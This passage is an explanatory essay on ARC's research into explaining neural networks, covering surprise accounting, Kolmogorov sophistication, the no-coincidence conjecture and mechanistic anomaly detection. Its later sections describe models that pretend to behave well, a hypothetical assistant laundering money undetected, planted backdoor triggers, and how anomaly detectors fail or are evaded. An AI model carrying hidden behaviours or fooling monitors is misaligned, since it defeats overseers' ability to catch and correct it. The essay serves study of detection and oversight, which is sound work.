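The number of bits in the example depends on what else the circuit could have been. ARC treats it as a random member of a population in which AND and OR are equally common and half the wires have a NOT gate. Noticing that the last gate is an OR would add only 0.15 bits if nine gates in ten were OR, and 2 bits if there were four equally likely kinds of gate. ARC also doesn't count the bits needed to identify which gate the explanation is about, although picking out one of 15 gates takes about 3.9 bits. Choosing the population is another reference class problem, and surprise accounting doesn't include a rule for it.

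The large differences arguably hold under any reasonable choice. Using 10 or even 50 more bits to describe the full symmetry would still leave it far ahead of 256. The small differences are less secure. The NOT pattern improves the total by only 0.08 bits, so one extra bit for describing the pattern would make the total worse. The stopping test is also sensitive, since a change of population can move a score from just below the amount of optimisation to just above it.

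Surprise accounting also looks much like minimum description length, an established method of choosing models. That method picks the model that minimises the length of the model's description plus the length of the data when described using the model. ARC compares its score with the closely related Bayesian information criterion, which penalises a statistical model for fitting the data badly and for having many parameters.

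Given the circuit's 256 inputs and outputs as data, minimum description length would select the rule "always TRUE", which is very short and fits perfectly. But this rule replaces the circuit with a simpler one and doesn't explain why the original always returns TRUE. Surprise accounting takes the circuit as given and compares explanations of its behaviour. Someone who states that the output is always TRUE, without deriving it from the gates, must still count the surprise of all 256 results. A description of the behaviour can therefore be very short even when every known explanation of it is long.

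### Bits and running time

A low total doesn't mean that the explanation is quick to find or use. A calculation that gives the same result for any weights adds no bits to the total, however long it takes. The score resembles Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data, which also ignores running time. Proof length, by contrast, counts operations and not coincidences.

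Wu's estimator for the transformer is fast and accurate, but Wu suspects that its total surprise exceeds the budget, which would be roughly the number of weights in the network. Wu had not fully calculated the total.

ARC's *AlgZoo*, a 2026 collection of very small trained networks, uses both kinds of score. ARC now treats an explanation of a trained network as a mechanistic estimate of how well the network performs. It defines full understanding as an estimate whose total surprise is no more than the optimisation that went into the network. In practice, it compares the estimate with one obtained by sampling with the same amount of compute. Labelling the parts of a network doesn't count as an explanation by either standard until someone uses the labels to produce an estimate.

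The networks that ARC has studied longest read a list one number at a time, update a few internal values at each step, then give the position of the second-largest number. The smallest reads two numbers, has 10 weights, and is wrong on about 1 in 13,000 inputs. The difference between its two output scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the positive coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions of the input space. In four regions, the network gives the right answer as long as the correct coefficient is larger. In the other two, the coefficients have to be almost equal, and they agree to about 1 part in 2¹¹. This gives an error rate of about 1 in 2π × 2¹¹, or 1 in 13,000, which matches the measured rate.

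ARC counts the surprise as follows.

- The signs of the 10 weights, and whether each of 4 weights is larger than 1 in size, cost 14 bits.
- Checking which coefficient is larger in four regions costs 4 bits.
- Finding the coefficients equal to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions costs 11 bits each, or 22 bits.

The total is 40 bits, and almost no surprise remains. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the optimisation during training, because training probably had to make the coefficients nearly equal. The estimate took only a few operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs for the same accuracy.

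This explanation is close to brute force, since it checks the regions one by one. ARC accepts it for a network this small but would reject it for a much deeper one. If each further step doubled the number of regions, twenty more steps would produce about 6 million. Checking them would take at least one bit per region, far more than the weights of a small network can hold. The size of the weights in bits is an upper limit on how much optimisation went into choosing them, so a region-by-region account that needs more bits than this can't be a full explanation. Checking every region would also take too long to compete with sampling.

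ARC's next network has 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. The researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They roughly matched the efficiency of sampling and think they more or less understand the network, though they are less sure of this. They also used what they learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

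The researchers have not found an accuracy estimate that can compete with sampling for a network with 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They found that one of its 16 internal units approximately tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and that others track the largest number with one recent entry left out. Using the same idea, they built a larger network by hand with 99% accuracy. But most of the trained network's other units have dense connections they could not untangle, and the errors in their approximations become more serious as they include more units. They have made finding a competitive estimate a public challenge.

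## Short descriptions, running time and structure that cannot be found

When researchers can't make sense of a trained network's connections, as with ARC's network of 432 weights, they may have missed the structure, or there may be none to find. They can't tell which without a definition of structure that doesn't depend on what anyone has noticed, such as the one from the mathematics of short descriptions.

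The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program in a chosen programming language that prints x and then stops. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. Switching to another language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two.

Most strings have no short program. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in 1,024 has a program more than 10 bits shorter than itself. A million coin tosses will almost certainly produce a string with a K of about a million. But a high K doesn't mean a string has much structure. As ARC's Michael Winer points out, we can describe everything important about a random string by saying that it's random.

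### The simplest set in which a string is typical

Andrei Kolmogorov, after whom K is named, suggested describing a string in two parts. The first part specifies a set S that contains x, and the second picks out x from the members of S. The total length is

K(S) + log₂|S|,

where |S| is the number of members. This total can't be much less than K(x), because the two parts together make a program that prints x. If it is close to K(x), x is a typical member of S. Any simple feature that set x apart from the other members would give a shorter description.

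The set {x}, whose only member is x, always passes this test. Its description is about K(x) bits long, and picking out x takes no further bits. But it only repeats the string. It has the same defect as the singleton class and the complete table of outputs in surprise accounting. The remedy is to choose the passing set with the shortest description. The length of that description is the string's sophistication.

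Suppose a string of 10,000 bits contains 1,000 ones in random places. The following figures assume that the string's length is known and ignore small fixed overheads.

| Set | Bits to describe the set | Bits to pick out the string | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 10,000 bits | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Strings with exactly 1,000 ones | 14 | 4,684 | 4,698 |
| This string only | 4,698 | 0 | 4,698 |

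The last two sets have the same total, but describing the set of strings with 1,000 ones takes only 14 bits, so the string's sophistication is about 14 bits. A tenth of this set's members have a 1 at any given place, so someone who hasn't read that bit should assign a probability of 0.1 to its being a 1.

If all the ones were in even-numbered places, describing this pattern would take a few extra bits but reduce the second part from 4,684 bits to about 3,604. The set of all strings with 1,000 ones would then fail the test. The probability of a 1 would become 0.2 in even-numbered places and zero in odd-numbered places.

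Kolmogorov's structure function shows where to stop narrowing the class. For each k, it gives the smallest log₂|S| among the sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ k. For the original string, it falls from 10,000 at k = 0 to 4,684 by k = 14. After that, each extra bit of description can only halve the set, which shortens the second part by one bit, until the function reaches zero at k ≈ 4,698. Narrowing the class is therefore worthwhile only while each extra bit of description shortens the second part by more than one bit.

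Someone still has to decide how close to K(x) the total must be. With an allowance of 1,100 bits, the set that ignores the difference between even and odd places would pass. No general method can calculate K or sophistication, either. To show that no shorter program prints x, we would have to rule out every shorter program, including some that run forever, and no method can identify all of those.

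### Descriptions that take too long to use

Every surprising property of a network gives it a shorter description. Suppose only one in a million networks of a certain size flags every message. Someone could then specify such a network by its position in a list of the networks that do this, which saves about 20 bits. But nobody could ever use this description, because making the list would mean running every network of that size on every message.

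Time-limited versions of these measures exclude such descriptions. The time-limited complexity Kᵗ(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps, where t depends on the length of x. A computer can in principle calculate it by running each candidate program for t steps. Sophistication also has a time-limited version. Winer recommends Luis Antunes and Lance Fortnow for a thorough treatment of sophistication, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues for recent work on epiplexity, a measure of what an observer with limited computation can learn.

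A program that runs quickly may still take a very long time to find. A pseudorandom generator can turn a 128-bit seed into a million random-looking bits in less than a second. The generator and its seed together make a short, fast program for those bits. But someone who knew the generator but not the seed might have to try 2¹²⁸ seeds, which would take about 10²² years at a billion seeds a second.

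Winer's example of a short but slow description is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It learned without human games, so a short program containing the rules and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, determines all of its weights. But running this program means repeating all of the training, and the result would only be the weights the estimator already had.

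Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the one before but faster to run. For example, the rules of Go determine which moves are worth considering in a certain kind of position, but working this out from the rules alone could take an enormous number of games. A longer program could state the rule of thumb directly, so those games wouldn't have to be played. Winer calls these ideas "half-baked".

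ARC sketched a simpler version in 2025. It would first look for an estimator that works without advice on programs that can't be compressed into much shorter ones that quickly rebuild the originals. If a program can be compressed, the advice would be the compressed version, and the estimator would work on that. In 2026, ARC suggested that the advice for a neural network could describe a structured distribution from which the weights look like a random draw. This distribution would play the same role as the set S in sophistication.

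ARC no longer thinks the idea works quite as stated. Suppose a network first applies a one-way function to its own weights and then uses the result. The weights might look random even if the result was all zeros. The estimator would need a short description of the result, which compressing the weights might not provide.

### Coincidences and the reasons for them

All of these proposals assume that a network's surprising behaviour has a reason short enough to write down. ARC's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), by Eric Neyman, takes this assumption from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, whose no-coincidence principle is that whatever looks like an outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason.

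Neyman's example is a world in which 11% of the digits of pi are 3s. In a million random digits, we would expect 100,000 to be 3s, with a typical deviation of 300, so 110,000 would be more than 30 typical deviations too many. Mathematicians would look for a reason for such a bias, and they doubt that pi has one because they see no sign of such a reason. The reason need not be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand roughly why, but they have proved it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

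ARC states the principle precisely using reversible circuits, in which no two inputs give the same output. Each circuit has 3n input bits and 3n output bits. The coincidence, called P, is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

For n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the outputs were random, about 1,024 of those inputs would give outputs that also end in ten zeros, and the probability that none did would be about e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁴. Yet some circuits have property P for an obvious reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones.

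ARC conjectures that there is a polynomial-time program, the verifier, that reads a circuit and a string of advice and then accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice of length polynomial in the circuit's size must make the verifier accept, while for 99% of random circuits, no advice can make it accept.

An earlier version used circuits that return 1 on every input. It failed partly because a verifier could run the circuit on a few random inputs and accept if it always got 1, without needing an explanation. Sampling is useless for checking property P when n is large. If n is 100, only about one in 2¹⁰⁰ of the inputs that end in zeros would show that a typical random circuit lacks the property.

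The verifier is more lenient than a proof checker because it can accept a few circuits that lack property P. Consider circuits that leave the first n bits alone and scramble the other 2n with no visible pattern. Only 2ⁿ settings of the scrambled bits end in n zeros, and each has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of still ending in n zeros afterwards. There is about a 37% chance that none does, in which case the circuit has property P by luck. Since some circuits of this kind will have the property, the verifier has to accept all of them, including those that lack it.

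If ARC required the verifier to reject all circuits without property P, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists doubt this claim. The 99% version is much weaker, but ARC expects that if it is true, nobody can prove or disprove it from the standard axioms of mathematics. Nobody could rule out that some circuit has property P purely by chance. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* proves that, given a further plausible assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies much stronger ones.

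According to a note on another copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, the conjecture dates from 2023 and is "partly load-bearing" for ARC's research, although ARC hadn't worked on it directly for some time. If the conjecture turned out to be false, ARC might lose confidence in its approach.

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, doubts Gowers's principle. The case that worries him most is the Hadamard conjecture. The conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues could not find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore has to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed a simple reason for it to be true.

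### Structure that nobody can recover

Even if every surprising circuit has a reason, finding that reason may be impossible in practice. Cryptographers study ways of rewriting a program so that it behaves the same but its design is unreadable. An indistinguishability obfuscator rewrites programs so that, if any two have the same length and behaviour, no fast algorithm can tell their rewritten versions apart. Winer reports that most cryptographers believe such obfuscators exist.

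One circuit always returns TRUE because its two halves are opposites, while another of the same size ignores its inputs and returns TRUE. Once someone has obfuscated both, no fast observer can tell from a circuit's code whether it was made of two opposite halves.

An obfuscated circuit still has a short explanation, namely the original circuit and the random choices used to rewrite it. An estimator given both could repeat the rewriting, check that it produces the same obfuscated code, and study the original. Obfuscation therefore doesn't refute the no-coincidence conjecture, which only requires that suitable advice exists.

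Canetti, Chamon and colleagues explore an obfuscator for reversible circuits that makes many small random changes, none of which affects what the circuit does. They show how a method for obfuscating random circuits of limited length could be extended to all circuits. The argument depends on a new assumption about how random such circuits look, which builds on a conjecture by Gowers.

If obfuscators exist, no fast method can recover the structure of every network from its finished weights, because someone could have obfuscated the weights. This doesn't show that the structure of an ordinary network can't be found, since training isn't designed to hide anything.

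### Explaining a network while it trains

ARC's answer is to produce the advice during training, before the structure can become hard to find. In 2025 it proposed a "train and explain" version of the matching sampling principle, the claim that a mechanistic estimator can be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. ARC treats training as an algorithm T that turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training data, into weights T(s). For every T, there should be an explaining algorithm E that takes the same seed and produces advice E(s) in at most a fixed multiple of the time T needs.

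The accuracy condition is the same as before, except that the error is now an average over training runs as well as over contexts.

Because E has the seed, it can follow every update to the weights and record new structure as it appears. If training included an obfuscation step, E would see the network before and after it. If E took as long as T, a developer would pay twice as much for a trained network with its explanation as for the network alone. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe".

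For its network with one very wide hidden layer, where only the last layer of weights changes, ARC believes it can learn the advice alongside training. For the compression approach, ARC was unsure whether E would have enough time to find the compressed version.

Matolcsi points out that a company might build its new models by further training an old one whose original training nobody watched. He thinks this could make the plan unworkable unless the company agreed to start from scratch.

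Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, separates the plan into two bets. The first, which he considers very likely, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second is that explaining a phenomenon isn't much harder than finding it. To support the second bet, he cites the history of mathematics, in which people working by hand have found thousands of surprising facts and reliably explained them. Gradient descent, the usual training method, now finds far more complicated behaviour, and he hopes that it can find the explanations too. He thinks this is less likely than not.

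His analogy has a weakness. Mathematicians choose which facts to pursue and may favour those they have some hope of explaining, while training selects whatever lowers the network's error, whether or not anyone could explain it.

### Advice that an estimator can't check

ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify the advice, and it gives two reasons for this in the case of "train and explain". First, an explaining algorithm that often gave misleading advice would already fail the accuracy condition. Second, some true advice has no short proof. If the training algorithm picks an extreme case out of a huge number of random networks, the explaining algorithm has access to the selection process, but it can only state that the network is unlucky, and the estimator has to accept this without proof.

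Requiring verification would take much more computation, because the running time grows with the length of the weights. If the small spam filter stores each weight in 32 bits, its weights take up 323,200 bits, and a time limit of 100 forward passes would become about 32 million. The estimator would need the extra time because someone choosing from 2³²³²⁰⁰ settings of the weights can pick one for which a small number of checks is misleading.

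The case for verification is strongest when the person using the advice didn't watch the training. They can check a proof without trusting its source, but unverified advice is only as reliable as the process that produced it. ARC's condition limits the average error over many training runs, so someone who receives a single network with its advice can't tell whether the error for that run is unusually large.

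### What an explanation should cover

Matolcsi's main objections, in a series of posts that ARC announced on its blog, are about what the explanation should include. A language model will probably follow "Barack" with "Obama" because it learned to from its data, and no analysis of its weights will reveal why a man of that name became president. An explanation has to take some facts like this as given. But if it also took as given that "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to", it would be useless for detecting a model that only pretends to behave well.

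When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was for a search algorithm with limited computation to build the explanation piece by piece. A scoring rule would lead it to the important pieces first, so nobody would have to draw a fixed line between the two kinds of fact. Matolcsi calls the choice of pieces "capacity allocation", and he doubted that anyone could write a suitable scoring rule.

He gives the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting the two. A scoring rule that favours simple explanations would reward a search that discovered gravity. The search could then use up its computation on physics the model hasn't learned and never reach any deception. Restricting the search to what the model "understands" might avoid this, but he wasn't sure the idea made sense, especially for a tiny network that finds the second-largest number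 in a list.

ARC also considered working backwards from a catastrophe detector, a slow but reliable program that classifies actions as catastrophic or not. The search would then only have to find an explanation for why the detector so rarely flags an action. Matolcsi thought this might make the problem easier in theory, but said that ARC had no actual plan for tracing the detector's outputs back to the relevant parts of the model. He put the chance of the full plan succeeding at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%.

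ARC replied to him in 2026 that its plan had changed. It no longer accepts any fact about a pure computation without explanation. For a chess-playing network, it wants to calculate how much losing a queen reduces the chance of winning, and to do so more accurately than by playing a comparable number of games.

Under the new plan, the advice covers all the structure that the network has learned, and would have about as many parameters as the network. It leaves out details without structure. The estimator works those out when someone asks a question, and captures more of them as its budget grows. A very specific question may need some extra advice, roughly as long as the question. ARC therefore thinks it no longer needs capacity allocation for pure computations. It admits that this makes the plan look much more ambitious, because the advice now has to be complete.

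Facts about the outside world still have to come from data. Winer says no mechanistic method could determine how often people ask a chatbot for homework help rather than relationship advice. He is willing to learn this from samples because the world's data, unless someone has tampered with it, has not been shaped to fool us, as a model may have been by its training.

In his simplest example, the inputs follow a normal distribution with a known variance and an unknown mean. The estimator uses T samples to estimate the mean, then calculates the network's average output from the resulting distribution. Suppose the variance is 1, the true mean is 0, and the network returns 1 for positive inputs and 0 for the rest. Averaging the network's outputs on the samples gives an expected squared error of 0.25/T. Estimating the mean first gives about 0.16/T when T is large, so it is more accurate with the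 same data, as long as the inputs are normally distributed.

To choose which facts about the data to learn, ARC proposes preferring simple ones. Recording that "Obama" follows "Barack" takes very few parameters, while the claim that a particular model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model. ARC would therefore have to derive the good behaviour from simpler facts and the model's weights. This answers Matolcsi's example, but ARC concedes that a capacity allocation problem remains, and that it has given this problem less attention than the rest of the plan.

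So far ARC has no worked example that would settle the argument. In his 2026 post, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag". In August 2026, ARC replied in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that it couldn't yet succeed "even for the simplest networks", and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be a huge milestone. ARC appears to be using a stricter standard here than it did for its ten-weight network, which it explained by hand, one region at a time. ARC's blog lists no later result. Christiano gives the most ambitious version of the plan about a 10% chance of succeeding before AI systems make ARC's researchers unnecessary. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

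## When to run the network and when to estimate

People who use networks today have to decide how much to compute before they know whether ARC's plan works. Savage complained that probability theory doesn't help with this kind of decision because it leaves out the time and effort of thinking. The statistician I. J. Good's distinction between two types of rationality does help. Type I rationality means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility, as if thinking took no time or effort. Type II rationality means choosing whatever has the highest expected utility after subtracting a penalty for that time and effort.

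Good also proved in 1967 that evidence that takes no resources to obtain never makes a decision worse on average, if the person deciding uses it sensibly. So the argument for always running the program is sound for a Type I reasoner. A Type II reasoner needs to know what resources the run takes and how much the result is likely to improve the decision.

### The value of a computation

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, computer scientists who worked on this problem around 1990, gave a formula for it. The value of a computation is

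expected utility of the action chosen after it − expected utility of the action that looks best now − cost of the computation.

The difference between the first two terms is the expected improvement in the decision. If no possible result would change what the person does, the improvement is zero, however much they learn from the computation.

Suppose a network is about to control a machine, and there is a 1% chance that its output will do £100 of damage. The operator can first run a copy of the network on the same input, which reveals whether the output is harmful. They can also stop the machine, which costs nothing if the output would have been harmful and £20 if it would have been harmless. Without a run, letting the machine go ahead has an expected cost of £1 and stopping it has an expected cost of £19.80, so the operator lets it go ahead. With a run, they stop the machine only if the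 output is harmful, and they lose nothing. The run therefore saves £1 on average, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that.

The run is most valuable when the probability of harm is 1/6, because the operator's two options then have the same expected cost, about £16.67, and the run saves all of it. If the loss were measured by squared error instead, the run would be most valuable at a probability of 1/2. If the operator had no way to stop the machine, the run would be worth nothing at any probability.

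Valuing one step at a time can lead an operator to reject steps that are worth taking together. Suppose the full run costs £2, but the operator can run just the first few layers for 10p. For 90% of inputs this partial run rules out harm, and for the other 10% it raises the probability of harm from 1% to 10%. Even at 10%, letting the machine go ahead costs £10 on average and stopping it costs £18, so the partial run never changes the decision by itself. The full run isn't worth £2 by itself either, because the damage it would prevent averages only £1. But an operator who starts with the partial run and pays for the full run only on the suspicious inputs spends an average of 10p + 20p = 30p on runs and avoids all the damage. Russell and Wefald's simplest method would reject both steps because it values each one as if the operator had to act straight after it. They knew about this weakness and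 accepted it because looking further ahead takes more computation.

### Deciding how long to decide

Working out the operator's 1% and the forecast of what a partial run would reveal also takes effort. A Type II reasoner should apparently ask whether that effort was worthwhile, then whether asking was worthwhile, and so on without end.

The economist Barton Lipman studied this regress in 1991. He modelled a person who chooses among actions, ways of choosing actions, ways of choosing those, and so on. Under certain conditions the sequence converges, so that a further level adds nothing new. The idea of taking every level into account is therefore coherent, although nobody could work through them all.

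Russell, working with Devika Subramanian, replied by judging whole programs instead of single decisions. The best program is the one that performs best on a given machine across the situations it will encounter, counting all its computing time. It may follow a crude rule, such as "run the network whenever a run costs less than £1", without checking whether the rule is worth following. This ends the regress inside the program, but the designer, who also has limited time, still faces it.

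The designer only has to pay for finding a good rule once, though. If that costs £10,000 and operators use the rule on 10 million inputs, it adds a tenth of a penny to each decision, which is negligible for a widely used network. But this is little help to someone facing a single unfamiliar decision, who has to stop deliberating without proof that it is the right time to stop.

### One network and one input

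For a single output, running the network is generally better than estimating. A forward pass usually takes far less work than deciding whether to run one, and most users want the output anyway.

But running the network doesn't show whether it produced the output in the usual way. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a financial assistant that buys stocks and moves money between accounts. In training, it scores well because it makes good investments. On a later input, it might score well because it has laundered money in a way the scoring procedure doesn't detect. Someone who runs the network on that input would see a good score in either case.

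A mechanistic anomaly is an input on which the network's loss, the number that training tries to make small, is low for a different reason from the one that makes it low on average. Such an input may look ordinary, and a strange-looking input isn't necessarily an anomaly, because the network may handle it in the normal way. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Mark Xu of ARC, says that looking for these anomalies is attractive because it might catch bad behaviour without anyone having to know what the behaviour looks like.

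### Testing the reason

Christiano and colleagues propose a test that uses a heuristic estimator G. Let M be the network, D the distribution of its training inputs, L the loss, and x* a new input on which the loss is low.

1. Find a set of arguments Π for which G(average of L over D | Π) is low. Without arguments, G should treat M like an untrained network and expect a high loss, so Π has to contain the reasons why M does well.
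2. Apply the same arguments to the new input, by computing G(L on x* | Π).
3. If this estimate is low, the usual reasons also account for the good result on x*.
4. If it is high, they don't, and x* is flagged as an anomaly.

Suppose a network sorts photographs into ten classes, and Π explains how it recognises aeroplanes from their wings and tails. Someone has also trained the network to answer "aeroplane" whenever a small checkerboard appears in the corner. A new photograph has a checkerboard in the corner and shows an aeroplane in fog so thick that the network can't detect the wings or tail. The network correctly answers "aeroplane" with near certainty, so its loss is almost zero. The estimator, using only Π, would give each class a probability of about 1/10. With the usual logarithmic loss, it would estimate a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3, and the test would flag the photograph.

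If Π also includes the record of the forward pass on this photograph, that record proves that the loss is almost zero. A heuristic estimator has to respect proofs, so its estimate falls from 2.3 to almost zero and the photograph passes the test. Every other input with a low loss would pass too, because the record of its forward pass would prove that its loss is low. The test is meant only for low-loss inputs, so it would never flag anything.

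The estimate therefore has to leave out the exact computation, even though somebody has already done it. Reichenbach's rule would require the opposite, letting the known result for the singleton class override everything else. But that rule is for deciding what to believe, and here the loss is already known. The estimate measures how much of that loss the usual reasons account for. Hempel made a similar exception for Jones when he excluded the class of carriers who stayed well.

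Brute force can also make the test flag normal inputs. If Π were a record of the forward pass on every training input, it would prove that the average loss is low but contain no information about a new input. The estimator would fall back on its default, predict a high loss, and flag every new input. Π therefore needs to be general enough to cover new inputs. Christiano and colleagues suggest searching for general arguments with surprise accounting, which gives exhaustive lists a poor score.

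Two related proposals in the same paper do give the estimator a forward pass. In the first, a fast network and a slower, more trusted one behave alike in training, and the estimator uses the fast network's internal calculations to predict the slow network's output on a new input. In the second, the estimator predicts whether a slow checking program would classify an output as catastrophic. The forward pass doesn't answer either question. Running the slow network or the checking program would, and it is left out only because it takes too much compute. An anomaly test, by contrast, has to leave out the computation that would answer its question even when running it would take no extra compute.

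### The diamond in the vault

The idea of testing reasons grew out of ARC's work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it has inferred about the world, not just what people would observe. Paul Christiano's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (ARC, 2022) uses the example of a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the vault's cameras will show, and the owner wants to tell whether the model predicts that the diamond will stay or that a thief will tamper with the cameras.

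The predicted pictures are the same whether the diamond stays in place or a thief swaps it for a fake between two frames of video, so looking at the output doesn't distinguish the two cases. Normally the pictures stay the same because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms, but after a swap they match only because the thief built the fake to look right. ARC suggests finding the normal reason from examples without tampering, then checking whether it still applies to the new case.

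In practice there may be many normal reasons, and even a careful training set may contain a little tampering. ARC's proposed algorithm starts from a number ε that is larger than the share of bad reasons in training. A set of reasons counts as plausibly good if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases in which the diamond looks safe. For a new case, the algorithm finds the plausibly good set that explains the least, and treats the case as suspicious if that set explains little or nothing.

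Suppose reason A accounts for 60% of the training cases, reason B for 39.99%, and tampering for 0.01%, and let ε be 0.1%. A plausibly good set must contain both A and B but can leave out tampering. Every plausibly good set therefore explains a case where the diamond looks safe because of A. The set of A and B doesn't explain a case where the diamond looks safe because of tampering, so the algorithm flags that case.

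It works only if reasons behave like terms in a sum, which a set can include or leave out only as a whole. ARC points out that if a set could instead include or exclude individual cases, some plausibly good set would explain any given case and another would leave out only that case. The algorithm's worst-case rule would then flag everything, which would bring back the singleton class in another form.

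The algorithm can also fail on legitimate cases. ARC imagines a billion equally common reasons for the diamond to look safe, with ε set to one in a billion. A plausibly good set can then leave out any one reason, so the algorithm can't tell an ordinary case from tampering. ARC thinks a smaller ε could manage this problem.

ARC is more concerned that the algorithm may flag a clever new defence against a robber along with tampering. If nobody tried to rob the vault during training, such a defence is also an unusual reason for the diamond to look safe. One possible remedy uses two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. When the defence works, both sensors give the same normal readings as in training because the diamond is still there. A thief who tampers with both sensors produces the same readings without that common cause. An explanation of why the two normally agree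 would therefore cover the defence but not the tampering. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

This was the centre of ARC's research in 2022. Michael Winer of ARC wrote in 2026 that nobody had turned the hope into a "mathematically well-defined conjecture", let alone found serious evidence for it. He couldn't say how it would work and didn't think anyone else at ARC could, though many of his colleagues remained optimistic. The idea is now an optional part of ARC's plan, mostly on hold while the researchers try to understand why models get a low loss.

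### Experiments with trusted examples

Experimenters work without a settled definition of "reason". They collect examples that the network handles normally, then look for new inputs that it seems to handle differently. They train the anomalies into the network themselves so that they know which inputs are anomalous.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested anomaly detectors on two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained each model to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 "Alice-like" names and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one of 16 "Bob-like" names. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with four of the Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with other names of both kinds.

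Most of the detectors compared the model's internal values on a new question with its values on the trusted questions. Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen Bob question a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen Alice question. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table gives the average AUROC across detectors for four of the ten tasks.

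| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked on every task and model. Some of the failures on Llama came from tasks where the model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob. But it had learned the difference on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than guessing on those. The population task was also flawed because "true" was the right answer to all the easy Alice questions and none of the hard ones.

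The most relevant scores come from questions on which Alice's and Bob's methods give the same answer, because the output then contains no clue to the method. A standard detector, which measures how far the internal values are from their trusted average, scored 0.83 for Mistral on these questions and 0.79 on those where the answers differed, so it didn't depend on the answer being wrong. It may have depended on the names, however. In an earlier version of the data, every normal prompt said "Alice" and every anomalous one said "Bob", and detection was easier on nearly all the tasks. A detector that recognises a kind of name can distinguish the prompts without detecting a different reason for the answer.

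An imperfect detector can still be worth running. Suppose 100 of 10,000 outputs are anomalous, each anomaly would cause £100 of damage, and investigating an output costs £2 and prevents any damage it would cause. Investigating every output would cost £20,000 and prevent £10,000 of damage. If a detector flags 90 of the anomalies and 990 normal outputs, investigating only the flagged outputs would cost £2,160 and prevent £9,000 of damage. Johnston and colleagues think their methods may be good enough when little is at stake, but not when a single miss would be very harmful.

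In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) make many small random changes to the network's weights and record how the loss changes on each trusted example and on the new input. They measure the new input's loss against the network's original answer, so they don't need to know the right one. If changes that make the network worse at recognising ordinary aeroplanes also make it worse on the new photograph, the two probably depend on the same mechanism. If the losses move independently, the method flags the photograph. The method doesn't compare internal values because an attacker can design inputs whose internal values imitate those of normal inputs.

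They tested it mainly on backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger such as the checkerboard. Across seven kinds of attack and four image datasets, it averaged 0.93 on a defence rating where 1 is best, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 0.98 for every type of backdoor tested, even in models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal values.

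Keenan and colleagues explain the success by arguing that a hidden mechanism has to use weights that ordinary answers barely depend on, because otherwise it would spoil those answers and someone would notice. That is plausible for a backdoor that an attacker adds to a working network, but less clear for the financial assistant, which might use the same knowledge of banking to invest money and to launder it. Their evidence beyond backdoors comes from images altered to fool the network and images of unfamiliar kinds, and it is preliminary.

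The method also has to exclude the new photograph from the trusted examples. Otherwise, the photograph's losses would correlate perfectly with themselves and raise its score for no good reason.

Neither experiment tests ARC's proposal directly, because both infer what is normal from a sample of trusted cases, whereas ARC wants to derive it from the network's structure. ARC recommended backdoors as a first test because researchers know exactly which inputs should trigger an alarm. It also suggested a more natural test, in which a character in a story gets a fact wrong. The language model writing the story may lack the fact, or it may have the fact and be portraying someone who doesn't. A detector trained on examples of the first kind would have to flag the second, even though nobody planted the difference and the text could be identical.
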